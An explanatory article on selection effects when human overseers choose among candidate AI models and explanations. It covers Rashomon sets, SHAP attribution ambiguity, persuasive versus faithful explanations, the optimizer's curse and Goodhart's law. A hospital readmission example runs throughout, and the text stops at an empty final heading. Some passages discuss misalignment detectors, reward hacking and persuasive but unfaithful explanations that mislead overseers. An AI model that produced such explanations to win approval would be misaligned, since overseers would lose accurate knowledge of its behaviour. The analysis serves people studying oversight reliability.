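# Selection effects when human overseers choose among candidate models and explanations

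## What overseers choose between, and how choosing can favour the persuasive

A selection effect occurs when the way someone chooses makes what they pick systematically different from the pool they chose from. An employer who hires by interview ends up with staff who interview better than the average applicant. The same can happen when people choose among artificial intelligence models (programs that have learned from data to make predictions or write text) or among explanations of how a model reached its output. The decision literature calls the person who picks a "decision maker", but for AI the usual word is *overseer*, which covers a developer, auditor, user or committee. Each model or explanation they could pick is a *candidate*.

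Overseers judge candidates partly by how convincing they look. If that appearance doesn't match accuracy exactly, even by a little, overseers will tend to favour the convincing candidates, whether or not anyone intends to deceive them.

### Fronts and sets

Suppose an overseer scores five invented models on accuracy and on simplicity, with higher numbers better on both.

| Model | Accuracy | Simplicity (0–10) | Does another model dominate it? |
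|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 3 | No |
| B | 73% | 6 | No |
| C | 72% | 5 | Yes: B is more accurate and simpler |
| D | 70% | 9 | No |
| E | 70% | 7 | Yes: D is as accurate and simpler |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. C and E are dominated, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to pick them. The remaining models, A, B and D, form the *Pareto front*. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that help people choose from such fronts. It notes that a problem with five objectives can leave hundreds of solutions to look through, when the decision maker usually wants one.

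The *Rashomon set* is a different collection, based only on performance. It contains every model f whose loss L(f), a measure of how far its predictions miss, is within a stated margin ε of the best model's loss, so that L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε. If we use accuracy instead of loss and a margin of two percentage points, the set here is A, B and C. C is in the set even though B dominates it, while D is on the front but outside the set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing.

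The table has a built-in trade-off between accuracy and being understandable that real data may not have. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that accuracy almost always suffers when a model must be extremely small, but that there is no evidence of a general trade-off.

Large Rashomon sets occur in practice. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted seven types of model to one set of loan records and got average test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. The models differed in how much they relied on each variable. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% and that of a two-layer additive model by 1%. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised logistic regression's loss by 23% and left the additive model's unchanged. An overseer who used these models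 to find out what drives loan defaults would reach a different answer with each one, and their accuracies are too close to give much basis for choosing between them.

### A hospital with ten models

A hypothetical hospital wants to predict, at discharge, which patients are likely to return within 30 days. Its analysts have trained ten models, numbered 1 to 10. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. All ten models score between 0.66 and 0.67. Each comes with a list of its five most important features, or inputs. A committee of doctors and managers has to choose one model.

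The numbers are realistic. *Predicting All-Cause Hospital Readmissions from Medical Claims Data of Hospitalised Patients* (2025) reports test AUCs from 0.64 to 0.67 across logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines. Published feature lists also differ as much as the committee's might. In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), prior admissions rank first by a wide margin, followed by medications, diagnoses and length of stay. *Comparative Analysis of LSTM Neural Networks and Traditional Machine Learning Models* (2024), a study of diabetes patients, ranks the number of lab procedures first and includes the encounter ID, a record number, among its top features. The paper suggests that the ID "might also capture unique aspects of individual patient encounters".

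Suppose Model 3 has a list like the first of these and Model 7 has one like the diabetes study's. Most doctors would choose Model 3, with some reason, because a record number is a poor basis for care. But they would also choose it because its list agrees with what they already think, and that agreement is no evidence that the list describes Model 3 correctly.

The hospital uses a committee, instead of having a computer pick the model with the highest AUC, because its objectives conflict. It wants to identify the patients who will return, spare nurses pointless phone calls, and treat groups of patients alike. Combining these into a single score would require somebody to fix the weights first, and Osika and colleagues point out that in complex problems decision makers can seldom state their preferences in advance, even roughly. People seem to work out what they want when they see the options.

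The committee also has knowledge that the metrics don't capture. A pharmacist may know that the medication count will change its meaning next month, when the records software changes. In standard learning theory, the choice among equally accurate and equally complex models does not matter, but Rudin, Zhong and colleagues stress that this assumes future data resemble past data, the data need no repair, and nobody has anything to add. In their experience, users are rarely content with the first understandable model they see, because they spot fixable flaws. The committee is worth consulting because of such beliefs, but they can also mislead it.

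### What an explanation reports

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) defines an explanation as a simple model, picture or text that approximates a more complex model in terms people can follow. The hospital's feature lists are explanations in this sense. Such lists often come from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP gives each feature an importance value for a single prediction. To get a list for the whole model, analysts average the size of these values over many patients.

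SHAP borrows from game theory the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the features, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and d the number of features. The share of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

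summed over every set S that leaves i out. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected prediction moves when i appears, and average over all possible orders.

A model needs all its inputs, so when "only the features in S are known", the analyst has to decide what to put in place of the missing ones. For example, a model might use prior admissions but not the number of medications. Its average predicted risk is 15%, and it predicts 35% for one patient with many of both. The analyst then has to divide the 20-point difference between the two features.

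The same model and patient can yield two different lists of feature contributions, both computed correctly, depending on how the analyst fills in a missing feature. If the analyst uses values from the whole patient population, regardless of what is known about this patient, revealing the medication count never changes the prediction, so prior admissions get all 20 points and medications get none. The analyst can instead use values from patients who resemble this one on the known features. People on many medications tend to have been admitted often, so learning the medication count alone raises the expected prediction, say from 15% to 25%. Each feature then gets 10 points if medications are revealed first, but prior admissions get all 20 if they are revealed first. Averaging over the two orders gives prior admissions 15 points and medications 5.

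The title of Chen, Janizek and colleagues' 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, refers to the choice between these two calculations. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, show that the choice of feature distribution can change the character of the attributions as well as their size. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two calculations agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, and features in hospital records rarely are. The same survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

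Examining a model's internals may not settle which explanation of its behaviour is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny neural network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits within the network that could each do this alone, and each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent readings as a chain of logic gates. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median count of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. These counts may not carry over to large networks, though the researchers reasonably ask why the problem should vanish with scale. They also accept that having several working explanations may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control the model, but it matters a good deal if an overseer takes the chosen explanation to be the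 only correct one.

### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. It is *plausible*, or *persuasive*, if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the more convincing highlights accompany correct answers, but every explanation would be false. They also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach and researchers should measure it by degrees.

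People can still help to test faithfulness by predicting a model's behaviour instead of rating its explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and it found that language models' explanations of their own answers do help. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are more doubtful, arguing that a language model writes its explanation by the same process that wrote its answer, with no separate access to how that process ran. These positions are compatible because an explanation can carry useful information about behaviour and still be wrong about the cause.

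Natural language autoencoders, a newer technique, raise the same difficulty. They turn a model's internal state into a few short English fragments, then turn the fragments back into numbers, and training rewards a close match with the original state. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a sentence can pick out a state without describing what the state does. The fluency comes from an initial round of training on readable summaries and a penalty for drifting from that style, rather than from the reward for matching. Still, the descriptions can be used to change the model's output. When researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one description and pushed the model's state in the matching direction, the model ended its rhyme on "mouse" about half the time.

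Herman distinguished descriptive from persuasive strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive strategy makes the explanation as faithful to the model as possible within a given form, such as a decision tree. A persuasive strategy gives up some fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience. This can be quite innocent, as when a tree is cut from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can read it. Herman worries about evaluation, because users better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If a user's picture of the problem is faulty, then past some point the user will rate explanations higher for resembling that picture, even as they become less faithful to the model. Her argument includes a second layer of selection, in which journals publish the methods that score best and other researchers copy them.

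Her position paper reports no experiment, but later studies fit it. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) describes a study with 698 participants, in which people favoured explanations they could readily accept given what they already knew or believed. One participant wrote of loans that "income matters." The study doesn't show that this preference causes harm. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that does show harm. Its 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a model when it came with a misleading explanation, although its decisions were equally wrong without one. The sample is small, so the exact multiple deserves little weight.

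The closest match to the hospital's position is a study of fraud review. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed 37 participants, including professional analysts, eight versions of Shapley explanations over 3,735 case reviews. The odds that a reviewer called an explanation clear ranged from 0.57 to 1.52 times the average, depending on the version. No version reliably made decisions more accurate, though some raised confidence. The usual measures of faithfulness did not predict which versions people found clear, so picking the clearest version would not have ensured a more faithful one.

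### Cherry-picking, bias and noise

Suppose the committee picks Model 3, and its list later turns out to have made the model look better than it was. One possible explanation is deliberate cherry-picking. A manager who wanted Model 3 all along may have tried different ways of computing the list until one was sure to win over the doctors. A related practice, called X-hacking, is an automated search through many models for one whose explanation supports a desired conclusion.

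But the committee may have been entirely honest. It helps to write each member's rating of a model as

rating = merit + lean + noise.

Merit is what the committee is trying to judge. Lean is a steady bonus for something other than merit. For example, if the doctors all believe that medication counts drive readmission, they will rate every list with medications near the top slightly higher. Their judgment is then biased, even though each doctor sincerely reports what they think. Noise is error that averages out to zero, such as the effect of a tired afternoon or a well-worded label. Even when judges are unbiased, with noise but no lean, the top-rated model will tend to be one that they happened to overrate, because the committee picked it for its high rating.

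Noise and bias call for different remedies. Collecting more ratings, or adding more judges who share the same belief, reduces the noise but not the bias. Appeals to honesty reduce neither. If the noise is about equally large for every candidate, the top-rated model is still the best bet, but its rating is too high, by an amount that grows with the noise and the number of candidates. Bias can make the committee pick the wrong model.

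### Choosing is not training

Besides choosing among finished models, developers can use human approval to train a model, repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever earns approval. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that choosing is not just a milder form of such training. In the post's invented case, 10% of training ideas yield an aligned AI, one that pursues the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of the others. Out of 100 finished models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developers instead train models to pass the test, and a small adjustment is enough to make a failing misaligned model pass, that chance probably stays near 10%.

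By the same reasoning, the hospital's committee can only choose among its ten models and cannot make any of them more persuasive. This is a protection, but it depends on overseers being more likely to approve better candidates. Suppose half of a pool of explanations are faithful, and overseers approve 60% of the faithful ones and 90% of the unfaithful ones, because the unfaithful ones are free to match what people expect. Then only 40% of the approved explanations are faithful, compared with 50% if they were drawn at random.

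MacDermott concedes that choosing helps little when the test is weak or few of the candidates are good. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, choosing raises the chance of getting an aligned model to about 2%. A commenter added that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, so trying another may gain little. Choosing is also hard to separate from training in practice, since developers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. If the committee rejected all ten lists every month and asked the analysts for something more sensible, the analysts would learn what the doctors like to see. A reply to the post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that almost any training objective already correlates with alignment to some degree, so developers have to decide which measures to train on and which to hold in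 reserve.

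## Working out how far the preferred candidate is overrated

A committee's rating of a model combines the model's merit with bias and noise, and noise alone is enough to make the top-rated model look better than it is. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. An overseer can use simple probability to estimate its size before choosing. By adding a term for persuasion, the overseer can also work out when picking the favourite leads to a better or worse candidate.

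### Three options of equal worth

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's opening example. An analyst estimates the values of three options, all worth zero, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, meaning each is right on average, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but the recommended option is worth 0, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. If the errors had a standard deviation of 4 rating points, the expected disappointment would be 3.4 points.

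The disappointment grows with the number of options because each one adds another chance of a large overestimate. A single estimate is too high half the time. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 87.5% with three options and 99.9% with ten. The disappointment grows more slowly as options are added because each new estimate is less likely to exceed the highest so far. Let m be the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which depends only on N.

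| Number of options, N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment, m | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 |

The curse doesn't depend on equal options or normal errors. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's. So the winner is overstated by at least as much as the best option, whose overstatement averages zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average disappointment is zero only if the analyst is certain to pick the best option.

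The preferred candidate is most overrated when the options have equal true values. When Smith and Winkler set the three true values at −Δ, 0 and Δ, the disappointment fell as Δ grew, because the best option became easier to spot. Their 2006 paper overstated how fast it fell because of a simulation error, which a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives a disappointment of 0.54 rather than 0.22 at Δ = 1, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 at Δ = 2. At Δ = 1 the analyst finds the best option 73% of the time and still overrates the chosen one by about half a standard deviation. Ben-Haim's notes still gave the wrong numbers twelve years later.

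Errors that all the options share do less harm. If the hospital tested all ten of its models on an unusually predictable group of patients, every AUC would be too high by a similar amount, but this would not make the committee's choice any worse.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The overseer starts from what options of this kind are usually worth, called the prior mean, and moves only part of the way towards the new estimate:

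corrected value = prior mean + λ × (estimate − prior mean), where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of true values among such options, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose models usually merit a rating of 60, with τ = 5, and a committee's ratings have σ = 5. Then λ is one half, and a model rated 75 has a corrected value of 67.5. In the example of three equal options, τ is zero, so the correction removes all of the apparent advantage.

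Shrinking can change the ranking unless the errors are equally large for every option. A model rated 75 by a hurried committee with σ = 10 shrinks to 63, while one rated 70 with σ = 5 shrinks to 65 and now ranks higher.

If the prior is right, the chosen option is on average worth exactly its corrected value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that choosing by corrected values gives, on average, options at least as good as choosing by raw estimates. But Ben-Haim objects that the prior itself needs a basis. People who know little about the options tend to assume too wide a spread of true values, and so shrink their estimates too little. Smith and Winkler suggest a partial remedy: shrinking towards a mixture of the prior mean and the average of the estimates.

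### Adding persuasion

All this assumes unbiased estimates. Now suppose an overseer's score for a candidate is

S = Q + A + E.

Q is quality, such as how faithful an explanation is or how well a model will do on future patients. A is appeal, the part of the overseer's lean that varies from one candidate to another: it raises the score for reasons other than quality, and would do so again tomorrow. E is noise. Suppose all three are normal and measured from the pool's average, and the overseer picks the highest score among N candidates. Then the expected quality of the winner is

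cov(Q, S) / sd(S) × m,

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and sd is the standard deviation.

When Q and S are jointly normal, the average quality of candidates with a given score lies on a straight line with slope cov(Q, S) / var(S), where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Candidates scatter around this line independently of their scores, so picking by score doesn't favour candidates above or below it. The winning score is on average sd(S) × m above the pool's mean, and multiplying the slope by that distance gives the formula. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, uses the same result to speed up database searches and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

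The table applies the formula to three invented pools of ten candidates. Appeal and noise each have a standard deviation of 1 in every pool.

| Pool | Sd of quality | Correlation of quality and appeal | Winner's quality | Winner's appeal | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 0 | +0.89 | +0.89 | 2.67 |
| Matched | 0.2 | 0 | +0.04 | +1.08 | 2.20 |
| Trade-off | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.19 | +0.77 | 1.85 |

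In the wide pool, the variance of the score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so its standard deviation is 1.73. The covariance of quality and score is the variance of quality, 1. The winner's quality is therefore 1 / 1.73 × 1.54 = 0.89, and its score is 1.73 × 1.54 = 2.67. The winner is better than a random draw would be, but only a third of its apparent advantage comes from quality, with the rest split equally between appeal and luck.

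The matched pool resembles the hospital's, where the analysts had already narrowed the field to ten models of nearly equal accuracy. The covariance is only 0.04 and the standard deviation of the score is 1.43, so selection raises quality by 0.04 / 1.43 × 1.54 = 0.04, while it raises appeal by 1.08. In effect, the committee picks the most appealing model, allowing for some luck, though it thinks it is picking the best one.

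In the trade-off pool, the more appealing candidates tend to be worse. The covariance of quality and appeal is −0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.4, so the covariance of quality and score is 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. The variance of the score is 0.25 + 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.45, so the winner's quality is −0.15 / 1.20 × 1.54 = −0.19. A candidate chosen at random would be better on average. The loss increases with the size of the pool because m grows, and it reaches 0.31 with 100 candidates.

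More careful judging also increases the loss. If the overseers averaged enough ratings to remove the noise, the loss with ten candidates would rise from 0.19 to 0.34. Noise makes the choice more random, and in this pool choosing at random is better than choosing by rating.

A correlation of −0.8 is strong, but Pareto fronts produce correlations like it. Of the five invented models in the previous section's first table, the three on the front have a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and simplicity. Even where quality and appeal are unrelated at first, throwing out candidates that are poor on both leaves a pool in which the two are negatively correlated. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and it is one of 31 known patterns for which *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) finds a mechanism in a model of judges who have only biases and noise. Trading some accuracy for simplicity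 is no loss to an overseer who values simplicity for its own sake, but it is a loss when simplicity makes a model look more accurate than it is.

Choosing the candidate with the top score lowers expected quality whenever the correlation between quality and appeal is below −sd(Q) / sd(A). If appeal has a standard deviation of 1, that threshold is −0.5 when quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only −0.2 when it has a standard deviation of 0.2. Candidates matched on accuracy differ little in quality, so a weaker negative correlation is enough to make the choice lower expected quality, but the loss is also limited.

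### Goodhart's law without anyone gaming the measure

Goodhart's law is the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People usually apply it to schools that teach to the test, or to AI systems that learn to get high scores from a scoring program. An overseer who picks the candidate with the top score also makes the score a target, even if the candidates are fixed and nobody is trying to raise their scores.

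Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same straight line for a measure that is the sum of a goal and a discrepancy. If the goal has variance a, the discrepancy has variance b and their covariance is c, then once the measure is high, the goal changes by (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) for each one-point rise in the measure. In the trade-off pool, a is 0.25, b is 2 (appeal plus noise) and c is −0.4, so each extra point of score goes with a fall of 0.10 in quality.

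They also show that the goal is sure to rise with the measure if the goal varies more than the discrepancy does. None of the three pools meets this condition, but quality can rise without it. With the wide pool's spreads, quality would rise unless the correlation between quality and appeal were exactly −1. With the matched pool's spreads, quality rises only if that correlation is above −0.2, which includes the case where the two are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "benign" when the goal keeps rising even though, among the very highest scorers, the score no longer helps to tell which candidate is better.

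### The case for choosing anyway

The formula supports human choice whenever score and quality are positively related. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar point in *The optimizer's curse*, where he says the forecast is too optimistic but the decision may still be good. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares ways of picking the best treatment from an experiment and finds that people who only want the best treatment should pick the one with the highest raw average.

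The formula also gives the gain from choosing. An overseer who could see quality directly would gain sd(Q) × m. An overseer who sees only scores gains that amount multiplied by the correlation between quality and score, which is 0.58 in the wide pool, 0.14 in the matched pool and −0.25 in the trade-off pool. The defender's reply is clearly right about the wide pool. It is also true of the matched pool but matters little there, because the gain is only 0.04 out of a possible 0.31.

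Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the chosen candidate's expected shortfall in quality, compared with the best of K candidates, is at most 2√(2v ln K), where v measures the spread of the judges' averaged error. This bound is loose; for the wide pool it is about 6, while the actual shortfall is 0.65.

Choosing the model from a matched pool did no harm, but the greater danger is that overseers will trust its score. The model is 0.04 better than average but looks 2.20 better, so they may monitor it less or use it on harder cases.

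### Irresistible candidates

The model assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one pool, that a candidate's score is its quality plus its appeal, and that the overseer always picks the top score. For a pass-or-fail test, Bayes' rule applies instead. The most important assumption is that everything is normally distributed, because expected quality can then only keep rising or keep falling as the pool grows. Arbuzov cites experiments by Gao and colleagues on best-of-N, which means producing N candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. In those experiments true quality rose and then fell, a pattern that normally distributed errors can't produce.

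Adding candidates can lower the winner's expected quality. Suppose quality and the noise in the overseer's judgment each have a standard deviation of 1, and candidates are equally appealing except for one in a hundred, which gets a bonus of 10 regardless of quality. The winner's expected quality is then 0.99 with 10 candidates, 1.08 with 30 and 0.77 with 100. It drops because a larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate with the bonus, which wins even if its quality is low. With thousands of candidates the problem fades, because the overseer can choose on quality among several candidates with the bonus.

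If appeal has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, there may always be one candidate far more appealing than the others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the discrepancy between a measure and its goal has a heavy tail, the two can become negatively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large discrepancies occur with low quality, and the goal falls towards its lowest possible value as the measure rises.

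Thin tails don't give complete protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a scoring system that errs only on middling candidates. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all of the highest scores go to middling candidates whose errors happen to be in their favor. The paper suggests that a link of this general kind between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explains the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

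Most of these results describe what happens as the score increases without limit. A committee choosing among ten feature lists is far from that situation. A developer whose software generates thousands of explanations and shows the overseer the highest-scoring one is closer to it, and has more reason to worry about tails.

### Correcting winners' scores

Several recent papers test corrections for the ordinary optimizer's curse on real choices. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the leading model's score in public rankings of language models is due to luck. They repeatedly drew small random sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models on each set, and recorded how far the winner's score on the set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled that excess to the full number of tasks to get their estimate.

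On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for the lead at 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. That adjustment of 0.9 points is larger than the typical gain between records on the benchmark, which rose 13 times in 2025 by a median of 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

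Shrinkage has also done well against real outcomes. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) compared corrected first results with repeat results for 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Shrinking every result by one common rule cut the average error by 12%, and letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments cut it by 21%. The paper's method also beat the raw estimates in a simulation where selection depended on two correlated qualities but the correction accounted for only one, somewhat as when an overseer is swayed by appeal.

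They explain that shrinkage needs no further adjustment when a company tests many different changes and launches the promising ones, but does need one when somebody tests a single change many times and counts only the successes. An analyst who computes one model's feature list in several ways, then shows the committee the most convincing version, is doing something closer to the second case.

Which correction to use depends on what the overseer wants to know. Suppose option A is truly worth 10 and B is worth 9, but an experiment estimates them at 11 and 12, so the experimenter picks B. The estimate of 12 is 3 above B's true worth and 2 above the true worth of A, the best available option. The difference of 1 is the regret, the value lost by not choosing A. Berman and colleagues found no correction that was best for every purpose. They recommend cross-fitting for estimating the chosen option's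 true worth when the options differ by up to half a standard deviation. This means picking the winner on one part of the data, estimating its value on the rest, then swapping the parts and averaging the results. The raw estimate did best when the differences were larger. Cross-fitting would therefore suit the hospital's near-identical models.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that a correction can make estimates more accurate without improving decisions. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping whichever rewrite scored best on a small test. In runs planned in advance, the final score on a 16-item test was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 other items. In separate runs, shrinking the winners' apparent advantages brought their average to within 0.6 points of the true value, compared with 5.0 points without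 shrinking. But using a Bayesian correction to decide which rewrites to keep produced final results no better than always keeping the top scorer.

An inflated score can be useful. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) observes that a model chosen for its lucky score is harder for a challenger to beat on the same test, so it is less likely to be replaced by one that is no better.

### What a pilot can measure

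These corrections deal mainly with luck. Appeal is harder to correct for because it looks like quality from the scores alone. Before choosing, though, a team can run a pilot where its overseers score some past candidates.

If the overseers rate each candidate twice without remembering their first answer, half the variance of the difference between the two ratings estimates the noise variance. Subtracting this from the total variance of the ratings leaves the variance due to quality and appeal combined. A team that attributed all of it to quality would correct the winner's score far too little. In the wide pool, it would shrink the winner's score of 2.67 to 1.78, twice the true quality of 0.89. In the trade-off pool, it would estimate a quality gain of 0.58, although quality actually fell by 0.19.

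Adding judges doesn't solve this if they like the same things. Arbuzov works through an example in which judges with their own tastes rank 20 equally good models. One judge overstates the winner by 2.09 units, ten judges with unrelated tastes by 0.66, and ten judges whose tastes have a correlation of 0.9 by 1.07. Adding more of these like-minded judges never brings the overstatement below 0.89. Afrin and Shihab prove that ratings alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, because higher quality and a larger shared error would produce the same scores.

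The team therefore needs a measure of quality from outside the panel. For a model, that could be its accuracy on patients discharged after the analysts finished training it. For an explanation, it could be whether changing a feature near the top of the list changes the prediction. The measure can be noisy as long as its errors are unrelated to the ratings, because such errors don't bias cov(Q, S), the only information about quality the formula needs. They do make appeal look larger than it is, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures of different kinds to anyone who wants to estimate appeal. Another panel with the same tastes would be useless, because it would count appeal as quality.

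Hu and Tang tested predictions from a pilot of this sort. For 72 first choices, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 test items, against a predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 items, against a predicted 3.8. Predictions for individual settings were less accurate. In one setting, the overstatement was 12.9 points, against a predicted 7.0. A pilot can apparently estimate the average overstatement fairly well, but it shouldn't be used to make a precise correction to one winner's score.

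The standard error of a correlation is roughly 1/√n for n candidates, so a pilot needs about 12 candidates in the wide pool, 65 in the trade-off pool and 200 in the matched pool to put the correlation between quality and score two standard errors from zero. A hospital choosing among ten similar models is unlikely to have 200 old ones for a pilot.

The pilot also cannot fill out its sample with candidates of widely varying quality. The overseers in the wide and matched pools have the same noise in their scores and are equally swayed by appeal. The correlation between their scores and quality falls from 0.58 in the wide pool to 0.14 in the matched pool only because the matched candidates differ less. A pilot that mixes good models with obviously bad ones would make the committee look far more reliable than it will be when it chooses among ten models with nearly the same AUC.

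## Fixing the rule of choice before seeing the candidates

A committee can run a pilot to learn how far to trust its scores, but it also decides which scores to look at, often after seeing some of them. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why choosing this way can mislead even people who run a single analysis and report it honestly.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts at peak fertility. The result was *statistically significant*, meaning that a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time if fertility had nothing to do with clothing. Gelman had criticised the study for the many comparisons its data allowed. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this.

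The remaining objection is that Beall and Tracy might have analyzed the data differently if the data had been different. They combined red and pink clothing, but a difference in pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all the other days. Another paper on a similar question, published in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have left those days out too and truthfully said they were following the literature.

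The 5% figure holds only if the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Suppose fertility affects neither colour, red and pink vary independently, and a researcher glances at the data and tests only the colour with the more striking difference. She runs one test, but it comes out significant whenever either colour would have, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. Her error rate is the same as if she had tested both colours and reported the better result. She sees only one dataset, so she never notices that she had a choice. In Gelman and Loken's notation, a test of data y with a fixed analysis φ is T(y; φ), while hers is T(y; φ(y)), because her choice of analysis depends on the data.

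### The hospital's forks

The hospital's committee meets to choose among its ten models. Their AUCs are nearly tied, so somebody suggests counting how many of each model's 100 highest-risk patients actually returned. Model 3 comes out ahead and its feature list looks sensible, so the committee chooses it. That is reasonable, but the same people might have acted differently, and just as reasonably, if the count had favoured Model 7, whose feature list includes a record number.

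| Choice | What the committee did | What it might have done if Model 7 had led |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Counted returns among high-risk patients | Called the count too noisy and gone back to AUC |
| Threshold | Took the top 100, as many as the nurses can call | Taken the top 200, in case the hospital hires more nurses |
| Test cases | Looked at five typical patients | Asked to see unusual patients too |
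| Explanation method | Accepted the first SHAP list | Asked the analysts to fill in missing features another way |
| When to stop | Stopped after one comparison | Asked for another |

The decision about when to stop comparing models can by itself determine which one wins. Suppose Models 3 and 7 are equally good, so each comparison is a coin toss, and the committee stops as soon as one comparison favors Model 3. Model 3 wins half the time if the committee allows only one comparison, and 94% of the time if it allows up to four.

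The choice of metric can matter just as much. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that predicted how widely people would share posts on social media. The researchers could predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, largely because so few posts get that many. When they used the same data to predict the number of re-posts, they explained only about 35% of the variation.

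### Plans and blinding

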